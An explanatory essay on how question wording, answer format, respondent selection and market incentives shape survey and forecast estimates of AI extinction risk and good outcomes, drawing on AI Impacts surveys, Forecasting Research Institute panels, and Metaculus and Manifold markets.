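AI Impacts, a research group, has varied question wording at random in its surveys of AI researchers, which it ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. According to its *FAQ*, the surveys are very similar. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results for 2022 and 2023. The 2,778 respondents in 2023 had all published in at least one of six leading AI venues the year before. Each respondent received a random selection of the questions and, for some questions, a randomly chosen wording.

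Randomly assigned groups should hold about the same mix of opinions, unlike groups of Metaculus users, who choose which questions to answer. A difference between the random groups' answers then comes from the wording or from chance, and chance differences tend to be smaller when the groups are larger.

Some changes of wording make little or no difference. AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research and gave examples of such research. In 2023, half of the respondents saw four examples, and the other half saw those four plus a fifth about bias in AI systems. The two groups gave similar answers.

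### The question about good and bad outcomes

The surveys' main question about a good outcome concerns "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point. They then divide 100% among five levels to show "how positive or negative" they expect its overall impact on humanity to be "in the long run". The surveys give rapid growth in human flourishing as an example of the best level and human extinction as an example of the worst. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the answers of 2,704 people.

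| Long-run impact of HLMI | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 5% |

The means add up to 100%, but the medians add up to 75%, for the same reason as in the Metaculus question on the five worlds. The same answers therefore give a 52% chance of a good outcome if we add the means for the two good outcomes, 35% if we add their medians, and 47% if we first rescale all the medians to total 100%.

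The 52% is close to the 50% on question 4118, but the researchers could also choose "more or less neutral", which received 21% on average. A Metaculus forecaster has to decide whether a neutral future counts as positive. If we leave out the neutral option, the researchers' figure rises to 66%.

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. This is the share of people who leaned optimistic, not the probability that AI turns out well. Someone who gives good outcomes a 30% chance, bad ones 25% and neutral ones 45% is counted in the 68%. Among these optimists, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the people who thought bad outcomes were more likely gave extremely good ones at least a 5% chance.

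In the AI Impacts surveys, the median for "extremely good" was 20% in 2016 and 10% in both 2022 and 2023. The 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* used the same five levels and also had a median of 20% for "extremely good", so the drop probably came after 2019. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in all three AI Impacts surveys and 2% in the 2019 survey.

Although the 5% figure held steady between 2022 and 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The wider sample in 2023 probably doesn't explain the fall. AI Impacts had invited authors from only two conferences in 2022, but in 2023 authors from those two conferences gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

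AI Impacts gave everyone the same five levels, so its surveys can't show how the chance people give to a good outcome would change if the list had three levels, or a third kind of good outcome. If respondents leaned toward an equal split, with 20% on each level, that would tend to raise the medians for both extremes.

### Three ways to ask about extinction

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts varied the wording of a question about extinction. Each respondent gave a probability for one of three versions, which all concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" but differed in the cause or the deadline. The last row of the table gives the answers to the five-level question for comparison.

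| Event | People | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" impact of HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The version about control describes a narrower event than the general version, which also covers extinction caused by AI that remains under control, for example if someone used it to design a weapon. The narrower event still got the higher median and mean.

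Nobody in the survey answered both the general version and the version about control, so the table can't show that any respondent contradicted herself by giving 5% to the first and 10% to the second. The people who happened to receive the version about control might have been more worried.

The difference between the medians is weak evidence that the wording mattered. A median reaches 10% when half the group answers 10% or more. In the group asked about control, 51% gave such an answer, compared with 47% in the general group. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a few respondents in a hundred can move a median from 5% to 10%. In groups of this size, a gap of four points would arise by chance roughly one time in ten, even if the wording made no difference.

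The means are better evidence. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives the standard deviation of the 1,321 general answers as 23 percentage points. If the answers about control were equally spread out, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of a gap due to chance, is

23 × √(1/1,321 + 1/661) = 1.1 points

The actual gap is 3.2 points, almost three times as large. Chance alone would produce a gap that big in fewer than one in a hundred surveys, so the wording probably raised the average.

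Mentioning loss of control may have raised the answers without anyone being irrational. Some people might have taken the question to mean "If humans can't control advanced AI, how likely is extinction?" Someone who thinks AI will probably stay under control could reasonably give a much higher answer to that. The wording may also have reminded people of a danger they had overlooked, as in the unpacking effect. AI Impacts could distinguish these explanations by giving the same people both versions and asking what they took each one to mean.

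The version with a deadline had a lower mean than the general one, as expected, because it excludes extinction after 100 years. Taken literally, the two means imply that about 11% of the risk is more than 100 years away. A commenter on *AI Impacts survey December 2023 edition* thought it logically possible but "far-fetched" that much of the risk was so distant. The means differ by only 1.6 standard errors, so the true difference may be close to zero.

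The gap between the general version and the five-level question is larger. On average, people gave a 16.2% chance to extinction or severe disempowerment in the general version, but only 9% to an "extremely bad" impact of HLMI in the five-level question. Chance differences between the groups can't explain this, because everyone received the five-level question. The general version also covers harm from AI less capable than HLMI, which could account for some of the gap. The format may account for more. On the five-level question, people have to take every point they give to extinction from another outcome, whereas someone giving a single probability doesn't have to think about the other outcomes.

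The effect of the wording is small compared with the disagreement among respondents. The means of the three versions differed by at most five percentage points, while the middle 90% of answers to the general version alone ranged from 0% to 70%.

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models the general version of the question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. This agreement adds little evidence about the risk, because the models have probably learned from published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk used a single prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how much another wording would change the median.

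### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts published the results of its latest survey in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the responses. The analysis covered 1,580 researchers, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The median answer to the general version of the extinction question had risen from 5% to 10%, and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%.

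Researchers' median estimate of the danger doubled, but reporting only that would be misleading. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, up from between 46% and 47% in 2023 (calculated from the table above). That increase of four or five percentage points was enough to move the pooled median from below 10% to at least 10%. The pooled mean rose much less, from about 16.6% to 18.2%.

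The change in the median between the two years is therefore the same size as the difference between two wordings in 2023. The median for the general version doubled to 10% in 2024, but someone who compared it with the 2023 median for the question about control, also 10%, would conclude that nothing had changed.

### Dates that depend on how people answer

Question format has a larger effect on forecasts of when HLMI will arrive. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half for the chance that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Both formats measure the same thing, how the probability of HLMI rises over time.

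In 2023, people who named the years reached a 50% chance in 2040, while those who gave the probabilities reached it in 2057. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

The difference went in the same direction in 2016 and 2022, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one sample. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the preprint of the 2023 results, say they don't know which format is more accurate. They give the two equal weight, so the published date of 2047 is a compromise between two groups that gave quite different answers.

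The numbers in each question may act as hints. A respondent who is asked for the year when HLMI becomes 90% likely may assume that it will become that likely at some point. A few respondents instead wrote "never", which AI Impacts entered as 100 million years. A respondent who is asked how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years can express the same doubt just by giving three low probabilities.

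The published date also depends on how researchers process the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that they have to decide how to fit a continuous curve to each person's three answers and how to combine the curves. AI Impacts uses a gamma distribution for each curve and takes the mean of all the curves, which gives doubters a lot of influence over the date. If three respondents in ten see almost no chance of HLMI this century, the mean can't reach 50% until the other seven give it an average chance of 71%.

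Asking about "all occupations" instead of "all tasks" makes an even larger difference. AI Impacts asked some respondents about HLMI and others about the full automation of labor, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions are about what would be feasible, not whether employers would actually replace anyone.

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
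|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations. The two dates should therefore be close together. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and don't know what causes it.

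The two questions also differed in their instructions and context, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of wording alone. AI Impacts told only the people asked about tasks to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had first considered when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. According to the preprint, people might also associate occupations more than tasks with physical work, or might think about when employers would adopt the machines despite the instruction not to. Together, the wording, instructions and context changed the forecast by decades, but the surveys can't show how much each contributed.

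AI Impacts also asked respondents how far AI had come toward human level in their own field since they started working in it. Projecting that rate forward gave a median of 19 years. Depending on the question, someone could therefore quote AI researchers in 2023 as expecting human-level AI in 19, 24 or 93 years.

### A share of a panel is not a probability

The wording of a question can also change between the questionnaire and the published report. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of LEAP, its expert panel, to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a given scenario best matched the state of AI. The average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the scenario of rapid progress. The institute's report at first presented such answers as the probability of the scenario. The institute later corrected this, and a commenter on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal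 Expert AI Panel* gave much of the credit to a critic called titotal.

The two quantities can differ considerably. If p is the probability of rapid progress, a the share of panelists who would recognize it, and b the share who would mistakenly report it when progress had been slower, then

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She thinks 80% of the panel would report rapid progress if it happened, and 17% would report it if progress were slower, because the scenarios are open to interpretation. She should answer 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 17%, or about 23%. Anyone who reads her answer as the probability of rapid progress will think she considers it more than twice as likely as she does.

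### From 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million

All of these effects are small compared with one the Forecasting Research Institute found among the public. It asked college graduates for the chance that humans will be extinct by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%, or 1 in 20. Others, who saw the odds of some rare events and then answered in the form "1 in X", gave a median of about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues report that the two groups' answers about the danger from AI specifically differed by a factor approaching a million.

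The institute changed two things at once. The examples may have suggested that a small number was the expected kind of answer. The format may also have made small numbers easier to express, since writing "1 in 15 million" takes less care than writing 0.0000067%. To separate the two effects, researchers would need four randomly assigned groups:

- percentages without examples
- percentages with examples
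- "1 in X" without examples
- "1 in X" with examples

Giving some people examples of more likely events would also help. If their answers were much higher, the original result would mainly show that people with no firm opinion stay close to the numbers they have just seen.

The lower answer isn't necessarily more accurate. A typical mammal species survives for about a million years, which implies roughly a 1 in 13,000 chance of extinction in any 75-year period. Humans are more numerous and more widespread than most mammals, so their natural risk should be lower. But 1 in 15 million is more than a thousand times lower, and that estimate has to cover nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI as well as natural causes.

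Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers may be less susceptible to this effect than the public because they know the subject and have quantitative training. They also note that respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about AI risk, and so presumably had more practice with rare events, gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. This is weak evidence about the format, because people who are already worried probably spend more time thinking about the danger.

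Other results from the same survey show that expertise only partly protects against inconsistent answers. Changing the question format doubled the researchers' expected time until HLMI. Of 2,752 respondents, 206 gave at least one set of answers in which a milestone became less likely to have happened as time passed, which is impossible. AI Impacts excluded those answers. None of its three extinction questions used the "1 in X" format, so we can't tell from its surveys how far the researchers' 5% or 10% would fall in that format.

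### Why small probabilities are more exposed

People usually answer in whole percentages, so someone who believes the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000 has to use decimals, answer 0%, or answer 1%, which is 100 times too high. Rounding 52% to 50%, by contrast, changes the answer by only about a twenty-fifth. At least one in 20 of the researchers who answered the general extinction question gave 0% or very close to it. Some of them may have meant 1 in 300, and others may have meant that extinction is impossible.

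When people believe a probability is near zero, mistakes also push the mean upward, as outlying forecasts do on Metaculus. Suppose 100 people all believe a probability is 1 in 1,000, but five of them misunderstand the question and answer 50%. The mean rises to 2.6%, which is 26 times what everyone believes. If all 100 believe the probability is 50% and five mistakenly answer 90%, the mean rises only to 52%. These five people would not change the median, but a question format that affects most of the group could.

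People also have less experience to guide them when probabilities are very small. Almost everyone has a sense of even odds from tossing coins, but few people can feel the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, so an example placed just before the question can greatly influence their answers.

Wording can still affect forecasts near 50%. They have more room to move in percentage points than a forecast of 1% does, and a longer list of good outcomes could shift them by ten points or more. But a forecast of 50% could change by a factor of a million only if forecasters went from undecided to almost certain of a bad outcome.

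The importance of the "1 in X" result therefore depends on what the forecast is used for. If we restate the graduates' answers as the chance that humanity avoids extinction, they rise from 95% to almost 100%, a change of five points. The difference matters much more to a government deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction. With 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530.

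## Does it matter who answers?

From June through October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts the same questions about threats to humanity. The experts specialized in AI, nuclear war, disease or existential risk in general. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) describes this exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

The tournament had four stages. Participants wrote down reasons for their forecasts and revised both as they argued with teammates. The institute rewarded good reasoning as well as accuracy, so people who disagreed had an incentive to persuade each other.

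The table gives median forecasts of extinction caused by AI. The public's answers come from people outside the 169. A dash means the figure is not given here.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| General existential-risk experts | – | – | 4.75% |
| Public | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |

For 2100, the AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. For 2030, it was 200 times as high, although both figures were tiny. Estimates varied even more within each group. Excluding people who answered zero, the highest superforecaster estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most of the 29 AI experts gave answers between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty.

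### Why the groups disagreed

The experts and superforecasters differed not only in technical knowledge but also in their ties to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible, many of whom work on preventing extinction. About 42% of the experts had attended its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who fear AI may join the movement, or its members may persuade others to fear AI. Either would raise the experts' median for reasons that have little to do with expertise.

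Participants also received a list of seven earlier forecasts of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. The list may have kept the experts' forecasts close to 5%, but the superforecasters received the same list and finished far below that. The list could therefore explain the gap between the groups only if it influenced the experts more.

Different expectations about how powerful AI will become explain only part of the disagreement. When the institute asked superforecasters to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. (The first figure differs from the 0.38% in the table because it comes from a separate survey.) That is still a third of the AI experts' 3%, and the experts would probably have given a higher figure too if they had assumed AGI.

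It isn't clear whether AI researchers or superforecasters have the more relevant expertise. AI researchers know more about what future systems might do. But extinction would probably involve a struggle that humanity loses, and judging that takes knowledge of governments, weapons and war, which are closer to the subjects on which superforecasters earned their reputation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups have been about equally accurate since 2022 on 38 near-term questions.

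### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views. Participants who weighed evidence impartially should have moved closer together as they shared what they knew. Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence that supported their existing views because they were unlikely to be embarrassed by the results on distant questions. The strongest believers in AI risk fit this explanation. They made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run.

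A simpler reason, judging by participants' accounts, may be that many of them barely argued. One said that only about a third of his group joined the discussion. Another recalled people giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is inconsistent because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions and produced very little after a couple of weeks. A few participants' memories can't show how common these problems were, but they make the tournament weaker evidence that serious argument fails to change minds.

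### People who came because they were interested

The tournament's organizers chose who took part. In other groups, people came together because they were interested in the danger, and their answers are much higher.

| Group | Event | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| 89 people at a Harvard talk, before it began | AI causes extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment, if companies develop it largely unimpeded | 40–60% |
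| The same people afterward | The same | 60–80% |
| 59 AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| 11 members of Samotsvety, a forecasting team | AI with the wrong goals takes over by 2100 | 25% |

At the Harvard talk in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation with Soares, who also took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers people gave before and after the event.

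Kestin and Soares's question closely follows the general version of the AI Impacts extinction question, to which AI researchers gave a median of 5% in 2023. They added the assumption about unimpeded companies and had people choose from seven bands instead of writing in a number. The bands may have raised the answers. Their midpoints average 50%, so an audience choosing at random would have a mean of about 50%, and the actual mean before the talk was 50.5%. This doesn't show that anyone guessed, but a pull toward equal shares, like the one Fox and Clemen found, would raise the mean of a group that thinks the risk is low.

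Another question gives clearer evidence about the audience because earlier surveys had used identical wording. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of American voters agreed, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. Opinion may have shifted between the surveys, but people who dismiss the risk were also unlikely to attend an evening talk about it.

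After the talk, the median moved up one band, although 54 of the 89 people chose the same band as before. The mean rose by only about six points. Among the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. People who already know the arguments have less to learn from hearing them again, which may help explain why so little changed in the 2022 tournament. The speaker was a co-author of the study, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report more concern, even though the poll was anonymous.

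The safety leaders answered in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security. Their median was 25% and their mean 34%, and the middle half of answers fell between 14% and 50%. Nobody answered below 5%, which isn't surprising, because people who think the risk is 1 in 1,000 rarely build a career around it. One critic of the survey also said the organizers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, and had given them memos promoting some of them. The organizers replied that many attendees probably answered before reading the memos.

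Respondents also understood the question in different ways. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

Samotsvety's forecasts complicate the idea that people with good forecasting records are less worried. Its members also have strong records, mostly on short-range questions, yet their pooled estimate of an AI takeover was 25%. They pooled their answers by dropping the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the odds for the rest. Takeover is a broader event than extinction, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.38% from the tournament. Selection may have affected the estimate too, since it was 14% among the five members who had not been highly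 engaged effective altruists before joining. With only five people, one or two unusual answers could account for much of the difference.

### Asking researchers what worries them

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London tried to reach a broader group by emailing 99,516 randomly chosen researchers who had recently published papers on AI and related subjects. It analyzed 4,260 replies. The team's paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), reports that 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater. In an earlier survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%.

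The 87% is a share of researchers, not a probability, and it includes people who think the benefits and risks are equal. The question also wasn't about AGI or any other future system. A researcher could be pleased with today's AI, expect it to cure diseases, and still give transformative AI only a 40% chance of turning out well.

The team also asked researchers to name their biggest worry about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse, 9% for misinformation and 7% for the effect on jobs. Another 4% named aligning and controlling AI, which overlaps with existential risk. Among researchers who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not think so.

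These results don't contradict the 5% median for extinction in the AI Impacts survey. Someone can give extinction a 5% or 10% chance and still worry most about misinformation, because it is already happening. A question about people's greatest worry ranks the dangers but doesn't show how likely people think the lower-ranked ones are.

O'Donovan and colleagues analyzed replies from only 4.3% of the people invited. The response rate they give, 7.6%, matches the number who started the questionnaire. If people whose main concern is existential risk were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be about 1.7% instead of the unrounded 3.4% in the survey. If they were half as likely, it would be about 6.6%. Existential risk would be a minority's main concern in either case, so the finding holds even with a fair amount of this bias.

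### Should anyone ask for probabilities?

The London team thinks surveys like those of AI Impacts ask the wrong kind of question. They argue that asking for predictions treats researchers as if their work gave them special knowledge of the future, that a single probability hides how uncertain and divided researchers are, and that respondents can't describe the dangers in their own terms. O'Donovan and colleagues add that the organization behind the surveys focuses on existential risk.

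Katja Grace of AI Impacts has responded on the methods of both surveys, and the London team refers its readers to her reply. Her survey's results are also a partial answer to the criticism. Her respondents' answers about extinction varied widely, so a question about probability can reveal disagreement if the organizers publish more than the median. Answers in words such as "unlikely" can hide disagreement, because one person may use the word for a 2% chance and another for 30%.

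By asking for a number, Grace's team can also learn what AI researchers expect, even if those expectations are wrong. The London team's objection is more convincing against people who quote "5%" as if researchers had measured the risk. The two kinds of survey would be more useful together. If the same people gave a probability of extinction and named their greatest worry, we could see how often someone who gives extinction a 10% chance is mainly worried about something else.

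### Who forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold?

Neither platform chooses its forecasters, and there is little evidence about who they are. The informal survey that Rasooly and Rozzi cite links most Manifold users to the rationalist movement, but it doesn't show who traded in the five-worlds markets.

A founder of Samotsvety gives little weight to Metaculus forecasts about AI because he thinks the site encourages people to make shallow forecasts on many questions. He guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had put in as much work as reading Carlsmith's report takes. If that share applied to question 4118, fewer than about 90 of its 451 forecasters in October 2025 would have done that much work.

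Forecasts made with little thought matter most when they are similar, as they would be if many people defaulted to 50%. Independent errors that are too high as often as too low largely cancel out in a median.

Still, the 20% is one man's guess, and more study wouldn't necessarily make forecasters agree more. Most members of Samotsvety had at least read Carlsmith's report, and they discussed it over several weekly meetings, but their estimates of the probability of an AI takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%. If Metaculus replaced its casual forecasters with equally diligent ones, we couldn't predict whether the forecast would rise or fall.

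### AI forecasters in the crowd

AI systems now forecast well enough to compete with good human forecasters. In a recent Metaculus tournament, people took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Bots' trades on Manifold move the price directly, but Metaculus normally excludes bots' forecasts from the community prediction.

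AI forecasts can still reach the Metaculus figure through people. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch gave a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would fall by half by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8, and came with 212 sources. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the question. A Metaculus user could enter any of these numbers under their own name, and the site would count it as a human forecast.

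This could make a crowd look more certain than it is. In Kauk's experiment, language models' answers about extinction varied far less than AI researchers' answers. If many forecasters consulted such models, the range on Metaculus would shrink and the number of forecasters would grow, even though most of the new forecasts came from similar models trained on similar text. Nobody has counted how many people do this, so we don't know how much it affects the current figures.

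### When the crowd changes but nobody changes their mind

Suppose 100 people forecast the chance of a good outcome. Sixty say 70% and 40 say 20%, so the median is 70% and the mean is 50%. A popular article about AI risk then attracts 25 new forecasters, who all say 20%.

| Crowd | At 70% | At 20% | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 40 | 70% | 50% |
| After | 60 | 65 | 20% | 44% |

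The median drops by 50 points and the mean by six. A newspaper could report that forecasters had become much more pessimistic, although none of the original 100 had changed their minds.

Metaculus's weighting makes its figure even more sensitive to newcomers. If the first 100 optimists and pessimists had arrived evenly mixed, just four newcomers forecasting 20% would bring the community prediction down to 20%.

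Both examples are extreme, because nobody's forecast lies between 20% and 70%. If a cluster of forecasts were at 50%, the median would probably stop there, as it may have done on question 4118. To show whether a real change came from newcomers, Metaculus could publish a second figure that includes only people who had forecast by the earlier date.

### A panel of the same people

The Forecasting Research Institute can make that comparison with its LEAP panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers it weights to match the American population. It plans to continue the monthly surveys for three years.

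In its first survey, in summer 2025, the institute asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where level 8 stands for the technology of a century, such as electricity. It repeated the question in spring 2026. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Newcomers can't have caused these increases. But the scale measures how much AI changes society, not whether the change is good.

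In the LEAP survey of April and May 2026, panelists answered a more direct question about good effects: what overall impact AI would have on the United States over the next 20 years. A somewhat or very positive impact was expected by 69.8% of superforecasters, 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public. These, too, are shares of people, not probabilities. Panelists could also answer without expecting transformative AI or considering the rest of the world.

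Optimism about the next 20 years didn't rule out serious concern about the century. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050, superforecasters gave a median of 70%, experts 62% and the public 35%. In 2022, by contrast, superforecasters gave much lower figures than experts for extinction.

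The kind of expert seems to matter less than one might expect. The institute compared how computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts answered questions about AI progress in LEAP's first three surveys. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected to by chance. But the questions covered topics such as electricity use and drug discovery, so the result doesn't show that the same groups would agree about extinction or a good outcome.

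A fixed panel also keeps any bias in how its members were chosen, and some members will drop out. LEAP can show whether its experts became more or less hopeful, but a different 339 experts might have given different forecasts at the start.

On one measure of a good outcome, though, the panel and the Metaculus crowd give similar answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that in June and July 2026, most groups on the panel expected average life satisfaction to be about 5.5 or 5.6 out of 10 by 2040, however fast AI advances. The population-weighted average in 2025 was 5.44. Metaculus users had earlier given a median forecast of 5.18 for five years after AGI. The dates and assumptions differ, but neither group expects AI to make people much more satisfied with their lives. Yet the panel's experts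 think American life expectancy in 2100 would be ten years higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress.

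## What does a forecaster gain by being right about a question that may never be settled?

Forecasting well takes work, and the reward for it depends on when someone settles the question. If that happens next month, scores and markets both reward accuracy. A common scoring rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance, and enters 70%, can expect a score of

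0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

If she entered 50% or 90%, her expected score would be 0.25, so she does best by entering the probability she believes. In a market, she would buy YES shares at Ṁ0.60 and expect to make Ṁ0.10 on each.

A forecaster can enjoy either reward only if someone settles the question during her lifetime. Metaculus may not score question 4118 until 2300, and Manifold's markets on the five worlds run until 2150.

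### The cost of waiting

If money can earn 5% a year elsewhere, Ṁ1 in 2150 is worth about Ṁ0.002 today. Suppose a trader gives Singularia a 60% chance and the moderators' market prices it at 38%. A share costs Ṁ0.38, but its expected payout of Ṁ0.60 in 2150 is worth only Ṁ0.0014 now.

Zero Expectation's *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* traces the problem to traders paying immediately and collecting later. If d is today's value of one unit paid at settlement, and p is the trader's probability of YES, she expects to gain from buying YES only when the price is below d × p, and from buying NO only when the price is above 1 − d × (1 − p). Between those two prices, she has no financial reason to trade.

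| Market settles | Today's value of Ṁ1 at settlement | Prices a trader who believes 60% would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| In one year | Ṁ0.95 | 57% to 62% |
| In ten years | Ṁ0.61 | 37% to 75% |
| January 2050 | Ṁ0.32 | 19% to 87% |
| 2150 | Ṁ0.002 | 0.1% to 99.9% |

Small probabilities are especially likely to stay too high. If the price is 7%, a trader who is certain that Paperclipalypse won't happen can buy a NO share for Ṁ0.93. She would earn 7.5% in total over more than a century, so she has little reason to push the price down.

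5% a year is a low estimate of what active traders give up. In the comments on Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), one trader with about Ṁ121,000 reported making about Ṁ4,000 a month, or roughly 40% a year.

### Loans and interest

Manifold tries to keep long-running markets from tying up traders' mana by lending their stakes back to them. In the version that Zero Expectation describes, each day a trader can borrow 1% of the mana still tied up in a bet, and she repays the loan when the market settles. After a year, she has borrowed back 97% of her stake.

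This helps a great deal with a bet that runs until 2150. If she stakes Ṁ100 and discounts at 5% a year, the loans are worth about Ṁ98.70 to her today, leaving a cost of Ṁ1.30. But at the prices above, her expected profit after repaying the loans is Ṁ58 in 2150, which is worth only Ṁ0.14 now, so she still loses by correcting the price.

In January 2026, Manifold also capped a user's total loans at 100% of net worth and loans on any one market at 5%. A trader who borrows against a bet about 2150 therefore uses part of her loan allowance for more than a century. One commenter complained that capping total loans without charging interest "just pushes people to invest in short term markets".

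Interest can compensate traders for the delay. Zero Expectation compares interest with loans using a Ṁ100 bet on a fair coin that settles in a week, made by a very impatient trader who discounts the future by 1% a day. The bet costs her Ṁ6.80 in present value with neither, Ṁ6.60 with loans, and Ṁ0.07 with interest of 1% a day. Manifold briefly paid 5% a year on open positions in January 2026, then stopped, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect the interest.

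Two real-money sites also pay traders to wait. Kalshi announced that it would pay interest on money in its contracts, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate*. Polymarket has offered 4% a year on selected markets "to keep long-term pricing accurate". The 13 markets on its list cover elections, national leaders and a ceasefire, but none is about AI.

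But interest doesn't give traders feedback. In a discussion of *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026), one trader argued that the lack of feedback discourages long-term forecasting more than the low return does, and wondered whether Manifold would still exist in 2029. The five-worlds markets can settle on time only if the site lasts until 2150.

Delay weakens Metaculus users' incentive to improve their forecasts, even though they have no money tied up. Someone who spends a weekend working on her forecast for question 4118 may never see her score.

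### Betting on later opinion

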